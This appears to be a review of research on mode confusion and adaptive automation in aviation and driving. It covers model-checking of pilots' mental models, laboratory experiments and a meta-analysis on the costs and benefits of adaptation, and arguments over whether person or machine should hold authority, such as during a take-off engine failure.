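The pilot should expect the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude exactly when the capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off. A checking program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks this condition.

| Event | pitch_mode | capture_armed | Will the climb stop? | ideal_capture |
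|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vert_speed | false | No | false |
| Pilot presses the capture button | vert_speed | true | Yes | true |
| Aircraft gets near the selected altitude | alt_cap | false | Yes | true |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | vert_speed | false | No | true |

The last row matches what happened in the simulator. The pilot expects the aircraft to stop, but the autopilot will keep climbing.

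### Repairs that cause new surprises

Palmer and Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had analysed this case by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding the selected altitude, so that a late change of climb rate would affect only how it reached that altitude. When Rushby made this change in the model, the checker found a new disagreement: selecting altitude hold during the climb now disarmed the capture, but the capture stayed armed in the mental model. A pilot who paused at 3,000 feet and then resumed the climb would have flown through 5,000 feet.

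Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, but they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. They also suggested that the autopilot might need hysteresis to keep it from switching rapidly between pitch modes.

Rushby next let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it, and the checker found another disagreement. Pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off cancelled the capture in the mental model, but the aircraft continued to level off. Rushby made the button do nothing in that mode. The checker then searched all seven states the model could reach and found no further disagreement.

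With this last repair, the pilot has to know when the button does nothing, which depends on alt_cap, the mode that the original mental model left out. A sensible repair can thus easily create a new surprise. Rushby chose this one for simplicity and did not know how closely the model matched a real MD-88, so the exercise offers little guidance on how to redesign that autopilot.

Rushby also added an event in which the pilot misremembers whether the capture is armed, which broke the invariant in many ways. Rushby fixed this by adding a light that showed whether the capture was armed and having the modelled pilot check it before every action. The checker then found no disagreement after any of the pilot's actions. The fix assumes a very reliable pilot, whereas many real pilots looked at a mode display without understanding it.

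### An adaptive example

The same method works on a small adaptive system, invented here as an illustration. A pilot and a machine share the job of monitoring fuel, and the model has three variables:

- holder: who has the task, the person or the machine
- believed_holder: who the pilot believes has it
- estimate: the system's estimate of the pilot's workload, low or high, which the pilot cannot see

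When the estimate becomes high, holder becomes machine. When it becomes low, holder becomes person. The value of believed_holder changes only if the system announces the change and the pilot notices. The invariant is:

believed_holder = holder

At the start, the estimate is low and both other variables are person. The estimate then becomes high, and the machine takes the task without an announcement. Now holder is machine but believed_holder is still person, so the two no longer match after a single event. Knowing all the rules would not have helped the pilot, because the change depended on a hidden value.

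This disagreement may do little harm, since both the pilot and the machine are watching the fuel. It is worse if the pilot notices the takeover but misses the return, because then nobody is watching the fuel. A light like Rushby's might not help, because a pilot who checks it only before acting has no reason to look while they think the machine has the task.

Announcing every change helps, but occasional misses add up. If the pilot notices each change with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the probability of noticing all of ten changes is:

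0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The pilot therefore has about a 65% chance of missing at least one change. To have a 90% chance of noticing all ten, the pilot would need about a 99% chance of noticing each one. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is doubtful because people probably miss several changes in the same busy few minutes. If the average stays the same, this clustering makes a perfect record more likely, but it also concentrates the misses at bad moments.

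A pilot who misses a mode change is wrong about the mode only until the next change. Noticing that announcement corrects the belief, while missing it too makes the belief right again by accident. In the long run, the pilot in this example would be wrong after about 9% of changes. The model checker does not account for these probabilities and reports a violation however rare it is. Designers would still need experiments to find out which disagreements are common enough to matter.

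### Defining surprise and confusion

In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) complained that researchers used the terms "mode" and "mode confusion" without defining them exactly. They define two situations as different modes only if the machine could later behave differently in a way that matters for safety.

They then compare the behaviour that the operator perceives with the behaviour that the operator expects. There is no automation surprise as long as two conditions hold:

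1. The operator considers every sequence of events that the machine produces possible.
2. Whenever the machine fails to do something, the operator considers that failure possible.

Computer scientists call this relationship "refinement". For example, a caller who has dialled a number expects a ringing tone or a busy tone, and either is fine. Silence would break the second condition, and the caller's own phone ringing would break the first. A mode confusion is a surprise that remains after the analyst has removed everything irrelevant to safety from both descriptions.

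Rushby's invariant is stricter because it requires exact agreement, whereas refinement allows the operator's expectations to be vaguer than the machine's rules. This is a problem in adaptive automation. If a pilot knows only that the machine may take or return the fuel monitoring at any time, no change would count as a surprise under refinement, but the pilot would still not know whether to watch the fuel. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that people can easily lose track when they must consider several possibilities at once. Their first recommendation is to make the machine deterministic, so that the same situation and input always lead to the same result.

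They tested their approach on a robotic wheelchair that could take over the steering to avoid obstacles. While writing the model, they realised the user could not see obstacles behind the chair, and so could not tell why it had taken over. The checker then found two problems they had not known about. In one, the user believed the steering returned to straight ahead whenever the chair stopped, although it could stay turned. After they dealt with these problems, a search of about 100,000 states found no others. However, the "user" was Lankenau, so the result applies only to one expert's description of his own expectations.

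### When the display leaves out what matters

Asaf Degani's work focuses on machines that operators cannot predict even if they know all the rules. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident in which Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then used the accelerator to drive at 60 for about ten miles. On the exit ramp, Degani released the pedal, expecting the car to slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over, and Degani lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection. The car's controls looked the same whether the cruise control was waiting to resume or was switched on with no speed set.

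Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, found a similar problem in an airliner. Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet and the autopilot begins to level off as it passes 7,000. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to descend. If the pilot selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to that altitude, but if the pilot selects 6,000, it keeps climbing indefinitely. The result depends on whether the selected altitude is above or below the one where levelling off began, which varies from climb to climb and is not shown on the display.

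Teaching pilots this rule would not be enough, because they would not have the number they need to apply it. Degani and Heymann conclude that the display must show either the number or whether the aircraft will level off, unless designers change the autopilot itself. A hidden workload estimate creates the same difficulty. Showing the estimate might not help much if the pilot then had to compare it with a threshold, so a plain warning that the machine is about to take over a task might be better.

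### Checking a design against a list

Leveson's group instead listed features that tend to confuse operators. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, give six: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects. They applied the list to a partly invented flight computer based on the MD-11 airliner's. Two of its messages looked alike but called for different responses. "ADD DRAG" appeared when the aircraft was too fast in a descent, and meant that the pilot had to use the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" appeared when it was too slow, and required no action because the computer would eventually add thrust by itself.

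A list is easier to apply than a full search, but Leveson's group learned from the MD-88 case that they also needed a simple model of how the operator sees the software. In adaptive automation, every trigger causes an indirect mode change, so the list would flag the whole design without showing which changes are most dangerous. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader method of hazard analysis, which traces how wrong mental models lead operators to take harmful actions.

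Byrnes and Sturton turned four of the six features into conditions that a program can check, and applied them to the international standard for adaptive cruise control. An early version, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019), reported 23 transitions that violated determinism, caused by three major ambiguities in the standard. Their fuller analysis, *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, found 46 such transitions and a total of 116 violations across the four conditions.

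| Condition | Meaning | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same mode, driver input, surroundings and internal values always lead to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The same is true even if internal values hidden from the driver differ | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | The same mode and driver input always lead to the same next mode | 8 | 8 |
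| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes without driver input | 24 | 18 |

For example, the driver may press the cancel button just as the car ahead slows down. The standard does not specify whether the system should go into standby or follow the slower car. Manufacturers could choose differently, so each car would be predictable, but a driver who switched between them could be surprised.

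Byrnes and Sturton called a violation dangerous if a confused driver could crash where a driver who knew the mode would have been safe. They modelled eight driving scenarios and assumed the confused driver took 1.5 seconds to correct the mistake. The cars started only 4.5 metres apart, which is extremely close at motorway speeds. The 62 dangerous violations are therefore more useful as a list of problems to investigate than as an estimate of risk.

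An adaptive system can be deterministic and still be unpredictable to its operator. The fuel-monitoring example would pass the test of determinism, because the estimate completely determines who has the task, but it would fail the test of consistent behaviour, because the pilot cannot see the estimate. It would also fail the test of direct mode changes.

### What the methods cannot cover

Someone has to write down a mental model before a machine's behaviour can be compared with it. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes it as a challenge to extract an accurate model from an operator, and operators' mental models change as they learn and forget. Rushby avoids part of this problem by using plausible models based on training material, because the aim is to find bad designs rather than to describe a particular pilot. This is a sensible way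 to find faults, but it cannot prove that there are none, because real operators may have a different mental model, or may have the right one and fail to recall it under pressure.

The method could still help designers judge whether an adaptive system is too complicated. Rushby suggests looking for the simplest mental model that an operator could use to keep track of the machine. If even that model has many states, people probably cannot operate the machine reliably.

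The number of states is also a problem for the checker. The control room with five shared functions had 243 configurations. Combining these with 243 possible beliefs about the configuration gives 59,049 states. Adding ten levels of estimated workload raises the total to 590,490. Checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states, but ten more yes-or-no facts about the plant would bring the total to about 600 million. Some search methods can handle more, but analysts usually have to simplify the model. Bredereke and Lankenau, for example, reduced the wheelchair's range of speeds to three values. Simplification can remove the feature that matters. For example, a model with only low and high workload cannot represent the gap between two thresholds that hysteresis depends on.

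A system that learns when to help may have no finite list of modes. It might adjust its help continuously, using dozens of measurements, so engineers would have to decide which behaviours to group as a mode. If the system kept learning during use, their results would apply only to the version they had checked.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) built a finite model of a driver by learning from a simulated one, which was based on a psychological theory of perception, memory and action. A learning program presented the simulated driver with sequences drawn from four possible following gaps, recorded how it accelerated or braked, and summarised its behaviour as a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions. A second program treated driving as a game and searched for a strategy that would keep the car from hitting the one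 ahead, whatever the modelled driver did.

The resulting controller does not intervene when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when the risk is high. This is close to adaptive automation, and the program builds the controller instead of only checking it. But the guarantee holds only if the driver behaves like the 13-state model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that exact learning is infeasible and that a real car could observe little of a driver's mental state. They have not yet tested the controller with people.

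Their model also differs from Rushby's because it represents the automation's assumptions about what the driver will do, not the driver's expectations of the automation. The controller could therefore prevent every collision in the model and still change modes in ways that a driver could not follow.

Testing is an alternative when nobody can list all the states. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether AI models detect that a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In one case, the user sees an error message but does not realise that the wrong software environment is active. Carrying out the request would not remove the error, so the model has to identify the mistake and solve the actual problem. Like Rushby's invariant, the test compares a person's belief with the real state of a system, but it covers only the situations its designers included.

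## What experiments show about the benefits and costs of adaptation

Researchers have tested adaptive automation by giving people several tasks at once in a simulator and comparing their work with and without adaptation. Many of these experiments report some benefit, but it is hard to tell whether the benefit came from the adaptation or simply from having more help.

### Ten minutes of manual control

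*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether doing a task by hand for a while makes people better at supervising its automation afterwards. The participants, who were not professional pilots, completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic system looked after the engine, and they had to notice when that system failed.

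One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the machine. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the control groups, the machine ran the task throughout.

All the groups were poor at detecting failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures, even though the task was automatic again. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%, which would take someone who had been catching 30% of the failures to about 50%.

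This finding supports the idea that short periods of manual control keep people alert to what the machine is doing. It is weaker evidence for letting a machine choose when those periods occur, because the fixed schedule worked too. A control room could follow a timetable without any sensors, and its operators would always know when the next change was due. After detecting a failure, the operator still has to work out what is wrong and take over.

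In 2020 O'Hara and Higgins knew of no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues also asked people to detect failures, with automation of high or low reliability. But they compared a system that responded to EEG signals with one that people switched by hand, so their experiments are more relevant to whether the system or the person should do the switching than to whether switching helps.

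### Changes on a timetable

*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) combined two proposed remedies for the out-of-the-loop problem: adaptive automation and an intermediate level of automation, which keeps the operator involved.

As O'Hara and Higgins describe the experiment, students had to track and eliminate moving targets while doing a separate monitoring task. The automation was at a low, intermediate or high level, and it changed on a fixed schedule. The researchers compared this with fully manual and fully automatic operation.

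How well people handled the targets depended mainly on the level of automation. Low levels gave the best performance, and intermediate levels gave the best situation awareness. Switching control between person and machine mattered more for workload and for the monitoring task, which people did better when control alternated. They probably had attention to spare while the machine handled the targets.

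A fixed schedule may give help when the operator doesn't need it and withdraw it when they do, so this experiment could underestimate how well a system with a good trigger would work. The experiment also leaves out the difficulties of measuring the operator's state and of following changes that come without warning.

### Help timed by signals from the body

In 2007 Wilson and Russell tested automation triggered by physiological signals on people who were controlling four simulated drones and choosing targets to bomb. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, estimated each person's workload from brain waves, heartbeat and eye movements. When the estimate was high, the system slowed the targets and gave the person quicker access to messages about the drones' condition. According to O'Hara and Higgins, this improved performance by 50%.

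O'Hara and Higgins object that a comparison with unaided work cannot separate the value of the timing from the value of the help. This is fair for the 50% figure, since almost anyone would do better with slower targets. However, Wilson and Russell also gave the same help at random times, and it improved performance less. Similarly, people in the steering experiment did better with switches based on their own EEG than on their partner's, although Freeman's vigilance experiment found no such advantage.

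### An adaptive aid that was nearly always on

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared manual, static and adaptive conditions in one experiment. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each completed twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions with a simulated drone and a robot ground vehicle. They identified the drone's targets, helped the ground vehicle past obstacles and responded to radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved, which happened eight times per mission.

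In the static condition, an automatic system took over the identification of targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the person had noticed too few of the first four changes on the map, with a threshold of 50%. In the manual condition, it never came on. The results were:

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
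| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed significantly more map changes and had a significantly lower workload with adaptive automation than with static automation, but they did not do significantly better on the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues give the improvement in noticing changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The percentages in the table imply about 35%.

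A more serious problem with the comparison is that the aid usually behaved the same way in the adaptive and static conditions. The 16 participants did four adaptive missions each, 64 in total. The aid stayed off in only four of these, all with a low task load. In the other 60, it came on halfway through and stayed on until the end, exactly as in the static condition. The participants heard and saw an announcement each time.

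The two conditions were therefore the same in 94% of missions, yet the results differed by almost 15 percentage points. The other four missions cannot explain this difference, because even if people had noticed every change in all four, the average would have risen by less than four points. Parasuraman and colleagues also report that leaving out the people whose aid had stayed off did not change the statistical results.

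Something other than adaptation probably accounts for most of the gap. It could be chance, since each person saw only 16 map changes in the second halves of their adaptive missions. People did far better in both automated conditions than in the manual one, which is good evidence that the aid helped, but the experiment is poor evidence that giving the aid only to people who needed it helped.

### When the operator does the switching

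In 2012 Sauer, Kao and Wastell compared adaptive with adaptable automation. They gave 36 people three hours of training on a simulated, highly automated process plant, then tested them for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise. Events in the plant triggered changes in the automation for one group, and the participant's own performance triggered them for another. The remaining participants changed the automation themselves.

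None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance over the others. But people who controlled the automation themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. Johnson (2025) suggests in *Teaming With Technology* that operators may worry about the machine taking over if their performance drops.

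With about 12 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected only a very large difference in performance, so the lack of a clear difference does not show that the arrangements were equally good. The reports of anxiety still matter, because the trigger itself may have caused some of the strain it was meant to relieve.

O'Hara and Higgins describe two other experiments in which performance triggers did relatively badly. In 2012 Kidwell and others had students supervise several autonomous vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they changed the automation themselves than when their performance triggered the changes, but their workload was higher. In 2013 Li and others had students move a simulated robot arm with four kinds of automation: static, adaptable, performance-triggered, and a hybrid in which the person and the system could both make changes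 and the person could override the system's. The hybrid generally gave the best performance and the lowest workload.

The students in the robot experiment liked the hybrid best, but they preferred their own commands to the performance trigger. They felt more in control when they gave the commands, and the trigger's unexpected changes had sometimes confused them.

### What switching costs

A change in automation can interrupt the operator even when it brings useful help. In 2007 Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi had students play Tetris with or without a projection showing where the falling block would land. Switching the projection on or off disrupted the mental rotation that the game requires. In the hardest version, students did better when the projection came on than when it went off, while the opposite was true in the easiest version. The changes followed a schedule, so some probably came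 at bad moments that a better system would have avoided.

Reinerman-Jones and others found in 2011 that switching was harmful when students supervising a robot vehicle were already very busy. More automation helped them whatever their workload. Critics of adaptive automation had predicted this. An earlier experiment by Cosenzo and others, with a similar task, had results more favourable to adaptation. When the task became harder, the students' detection of threats suffered less with adaptive than with static automation, but it also suffered less with no automation.

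In 2013 Taylor and others studied whether the type of help matters. Sixty students drove a robot vehicle and watched its video for enemies and a map for changes. Most of the work was visual. One group had an alert that sounded whenever the map changed, and the other had automatic driving. The group with the alert noticed 55% of the map changes, compared with 42% for the group with automatic driving. Heart rate measurements suggested that adaptation lowered workload for the group with the alert and raised it for the other group.

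O'Hara and Higgins describe this as a success for adaptive automation when the help matches the task. The performance results were more mixed. Students with the sound alert noticed 50% of the map changes when the alert was adaptive and 60% when it was static. Students across both types of help spotted slightly more enemies with adaptive automation, 75% compared with 71%.

The design of the experiment explains much of this. The task switched between easy and hard every six minutes, and the adaptive help switched on or off three minutes after each change, to represent the time a real system would need to detect it. The help was therefore on for half of the time in hard periods and half of the time in easy ones. In effect, the experiment compared help that was always available with help that was available half the time, at moments unrelated to how hard the task was. Students with an alert for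 only half the map changes would naturally miss more of them. A slow trigger can thus cancel the main advantage of adapting.

### The average of 35 studies

Johnson combined the results of 35 studies published between 2000 and August 2025. Because the studies used different tasks and scales, the analysis expresses every result as Hedges' g, which measures a difference relative to how much individual scores vary:

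g = (average with adaptation − average without) / standard deviation × correction

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average. The correction, approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for a total of N people in two separate groups, makes the result slightly smaller when there are few participants. Suppose two groups of 16 score 74 and 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10. The correction is 0.97, so g is (74 − 70)/10 × 0.97, or about 0.39. Lower workload is better, so the analysis reverses the sign for workload to make a positive g always mean an improvement.

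g can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation does better than a randomly chosen person from the other group. If adaptive automation had no effect, this probability would be 50%. The last column of the table gives the probability for each of Johnson's averages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the person with adaptation does better |
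|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety measures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others | 61% |

The benefits of adaptation are moderate. People did their main task faster or more accurately with it in only about half of the studies. In some of the others, ordinary automation already did the job well, so there was little to improve.

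There are several reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. Johnson gives all of them as approximate. The three confidence intervals each extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be an odd coincidence for outcomes that different sets of studies measured in different ways. The paper does not list the 35 studies, and two that it uses as evidence on workload are missing from its references, so other researchers cannot easily check or repeat the calculation.

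The average also does not show how much the effect varies between systems. A confidence interval shows only the uncertainty about the average, and the effect of a particular system may be very different. If the true effects on performance averaged 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.4 between systems, for example, about one system in five would make performance worse. Johnson's method includes statistics that measure this variation, but the paper does not report their values. It ranks triggers based on the operator's state as giving the largest benefits and those based on performance as giving the smallest, but it gives no separate averages to support the ranking.

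Johnson also counts both adaptive and adaptable automation as "adaptive". If adaptable systems produced much of the benefit, designers could learn little from the average about machines that change by themselves. This grouping can cause confusion, as with the experiment by Sauer, Kao and Wastell. Johnson cites it as a case where adaptation did not improve performance, but all three of its groups had automation that could change, so it lacked the static or manual group that Johnson's own criteria require.

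Laboratory studies rarely have accidents to count, so researchers mostly judge safety by situation awareness, detection of critical events and responses to failures. Greater trust counts as a benefit only if the machine deserves it, because an operator who trusts an adaptive system too much may assume that it will catch every problem.

The largest gap in the evidence is on skill retention, because preserving skills was one of the original reasons for adaptive automation. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over a long period. Two had participants do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive automation and those who had used static automation. The other suggested that adaptive automation had made people slightly worse at the task, because the machine had handled the critical parts.

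### How the comparison decides the result

In their review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins similarly concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions that the research cannot explain. They expect it to reduce workload compared with manual control but to increase workload compared with static automation, because the operator has to keep track of the changes.

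An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose operators rate their workload at 60 with manual control, 55 with a little static automation, 40 with a lot of static automation and 45 with an adaptive system. Researchers could report that adaptation reduced workload by 15 points, reduced it by 10 or increased it by 5, depending on the comparison they chose. The average, a reduction of about 7 points, does not match any of the three comparisons. Johnson's average for workload mixes manual and static comparisons in this way.

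The experiments that O'Hara and Higgins describe give little support to their expectation about static automation. In the 2009 drone and robot missions, workload ratings were lower with adaptive automation. De Visser and Parasuraman found the same in 2011, as did Calhoun and others in one of two experiments with simulated drones. The difference was not significant in Calhoun's other experiment or in Cosenzo's. The expectation is still reasonable for a static system that already does most of the work, since an adaptive one would sometimes return some of that work to the operator.

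The 2009 figures also show how much comparing adaptive automation only with manual control can exaggerate the benefit of adapting. Workload was 18.7 points lower with adaptive automation than with manual control, but static automation alone accounted for 10 of those points. Without a static group in the experiment, the full 18.7 points would have seemed to come from adapting.

Each type of comparison answers a different question:

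| Adaptive automation compared with | What else differs, apart from when the help comes |
|---|---|
| Manual control | One group has help and the other has none |
| Static automation | Usually the total amount of help |
| The same help at random times, or at times that suited someone else | Very little |
| Adaptable automation | The operator has control, and the extra work of using it |

The most useful way to test whether a machine can choose good moments to help is to compare its timing with random or borrowed timing, but few experiments do this. A company deciding whether to buy an adaptive system may care more about how it compares with the best static system it could have instead, even if the two give different amounts of help.

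In some experiments, the adaptive and non-adaptive systems also give different types of help. O'Hara and Higgins describe a driving experiment from 2012 in which an adaptive system alerted drivers who were leaving their lane, while the non-adaptive system showed their position on a display. Drivers stayed closer to the centre of the lane with the adaptive system. But an alert attracts attention, which a display may not do, so the experiment could not show that adaptation caused the difference.

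### Whether short experiments can reveal rare surprises

Even a perfect comparison of averages could miss the main danger that critics describe, an occasional change that leaves the operator badly confused. Suppose an adaptive system causes one such surprise in every 1,000 hours of use. In a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day, this would happen about four times a day. An experiment with 36 people working for four hours each gives 144 hours of use, and would have only about a 13% chance of including even one:

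1 − e^(−144/1,000) ≈ 0.13

If the experiment ended without a surprise, the researchers could not confidently rule out a rate of one surprise every 48 hours. By a standard rule of thumb, after n hours without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n per hour. Many experiments are much shorter. The adaptive missions of 2009 totalled little more than five hours across all 16 people.

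Researchers can get around this by causing failures on purpose, as the 1996 experiment did, but people who experience frequent failures learn to expect them. Vogl and colleagues describe a simulated lunar landing in which Marquez and Ramirez varied how often the automation failed. Participants detected failures more accurately when failures were more frequent, whatever the level of automation. Experiments with many failures may therefore make operators look better prepared than they would be after months without one. Only the first failure is likely to be a surprise, so each participant provides very little evidence about how people react to unexpected failures.

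O'Hara and Higgins point out that most of the studies used students with little training, on desktop simulations much simpler than a real control room. This could bias the results in either direction. Students may be confused by a change that a trained operator would understand at once, but they may watch the machine more closely than an experienced operator would because they have not spent years relying on one. A simple simulation also has few functions that can interact in unexpected ways.

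Testing with professionals remains uncommon. Vogl and colleagues selected 133 aviation research articles published from 2014 to 2023 for full review. Most were literature reviews, design specifications or theoretical papers, and only 13 used an adaptive system.

Laboratory experiments lasting a few hours can show that a particular aid reduces workload or that a performance trigger annoys people, but they are too short to show whether operators lose skill, stop checking the machine or start to misjudge what triggers it. Surveys of working operators, like the one Sarter and Woods used for the 737, could help, but only if the operators have used an adaptive system in their daily work long enough to have been surprised by it.

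## Who should decide when control shifts, and how the change should be shown

An adaptive system's assessment of whether the operator needs help sometimes differs from the operator's own. In 1994 Charles Billings and David Woods warned that self-adapting automation could take away the authority pilots need to be responsible for a flight. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, draws on Billings's work and gives two reasons for keeping people in command: the user is ultimately responsible for the task, and automation can fail.

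In *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, Inagaki (2003) points out a practical consequence of the second reason. If a computer that may fail decides when to take over, operators may have to monitor its decisions constantly on top of their original work.

The main counterargument, from Rouse, is that people who need help are often too busy to arrange it. Rouse added that someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

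The early experiments that Inagaki reviews give mixed evidence on whether the person or the computer should decide. In 1991 Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate a tracking task. Two years later, Hilburn and others found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation without asking. But Harris and others found that leaving the decision to people could work less well when workload changed suddenly or unexpectedly, and that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on when they should. These were laboratory studies of people juggling several simple tasks, so they are a weak guide to how large the differences would be in a cockpit. They do suggest that people are worst at requesting automation in the conditions that adaptive automation was meant for.

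### Delegation

In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators should delegate work to a machine as people do in a team. One version, Playbook, is modelled on sports teams, whose captain can call a rehearsed play with a single word. As O'Hara and Higgins describe it, designers group related tasks into plays that define what the person and the machine each do. The operator calls a play and fills in details such as times and places. Planning software then warns the operator if resources such as fuel are insufficient. While the play runs, the software makes only fine adjustments.

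For example, an operator might choose "search" for two drones, mark a valley on the map and set a deadline. The operator decides that the machine will fly the drones but does not have to plot each route. This is adaptable automation with much of the instruction prepared in advance.

In a 2005 experiment by Parasuraman and others, people controlling unmanned vehicles succeeded more often and finished sooner with Playbook, which let them choose the level of control, than with an interface that offered only one level. The advantage shrank as the number of vehicles grew. The results show that having a choice of levels helped, but the experiment did not compare delegation with a machine that chose the level itself. In a later usability test, pilots and non-pilots found a similar interface easy to use but wanted more flexible ways of switching between levels.

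Delegation does not entirely prevent surprises, because one crew member can call a play without the others noticing. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 studies and found that operators who control the automation tend to change it as little as possible. As a result, they may never form a full mental model of what it can do. They may also be too busy to choose a suitable level, or realise they need help only when it is too late. One suggestion in the review is that the machine should remind operators that more help is available, which brings back the problem of deciding when to interrupt them.

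### When there is no time to ask

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argued that keeping a person in charge at all times can be less safe than letting authority move between person and machine. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1 there may be too little runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop the aircraft.

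Inagaki's mathematical model makes three assumptions:

1. The sensor that detects engine failures sometimes gives a false alert.
2. The pilot may misunderstand the situation or hesitate, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.
3. Wrong and late decisions have costs, which vary with the situation.

The model compares the expected loss, meaning the average cost of mistakes, when either the pilot or the computer decides after an alert. An invented example, much simpler than Inagaki's model, shows why the answer depends on speed. Suppose one alert in ten is false and the computer stops the aircraft after every alert. The pilot recognises half of the false alerts, but hesitates for too long after 4% of all alerts. The expected loss is:

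chance of a needless stop × its cost + chance of a late decision × its cost

| Speed | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a late decision | Expected loss if the computer decides | Expected loss if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Almost at V1 | 5 | 100 | 0.50 | 4.25 |

At low speed, hesitation does no harm and the pilot's judgement prevents some needless stops, so the pilot should decide. Close to V1, the harm from even rare hesitation outweighs that advantage, so the automation should decide. If the pilot never hesitated, their expected loss close to V1 would be only 0.25, and the pilot should decide there too.

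Inagaki found that the pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should have it depends on the situation. Inagaki also showed that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display changed. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it. A display could give the instruction directly. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999, better displays alone did not make people's decisions as accurate as trading authority with the computer did.

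The argument is convincing for this kind of decision because the event is well defined, the correct rule is known, and a delay of a second can be disastrous. It is much weaker for a machine that takes over when it estimates that the pilot is overloaded, because that estimate is far less reliable than an engine sensor and a few seconds' delay usually matters less. Moving authority at a certain speed also creates an indirect mode change, and a pilot who is unsure whether the computer is about to brake has one more thing to work out in those two seconds.

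Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, also argues on moral grounds that a machine may take a life-saving action without an instruction at the time if the operator approved such actions beforehand. Fighter aircraft already have such a system to prevent them from flying into the ground. It warns the pilot to pull up and does nothing more if the pilot does so forcefully. If the pilot does not respond, perhaps because they have lost consciousness, the computer pulls the aircraft up.

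Inagaki would extend this to cases where a person's actions contradict each other. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, received a warning that they were about to hit a mountain. The pilot pulled up and applied full thrust, but the crew had not retracted the speed brakes, wing panels they had raised earlier to descend faster, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have saved it, and can hardly imagine why anyone would want speed brakes and full thrust together.

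Automatic retraction seems a good idea in this case because it serves what the pilot is plainly trying to do. But if a designer can't think of an exception, that is weak evidence that none exists. Prior approval has the same limit, because pilots can approve only the actions and situations that someone has described to them.

### Approval, veto and acting first

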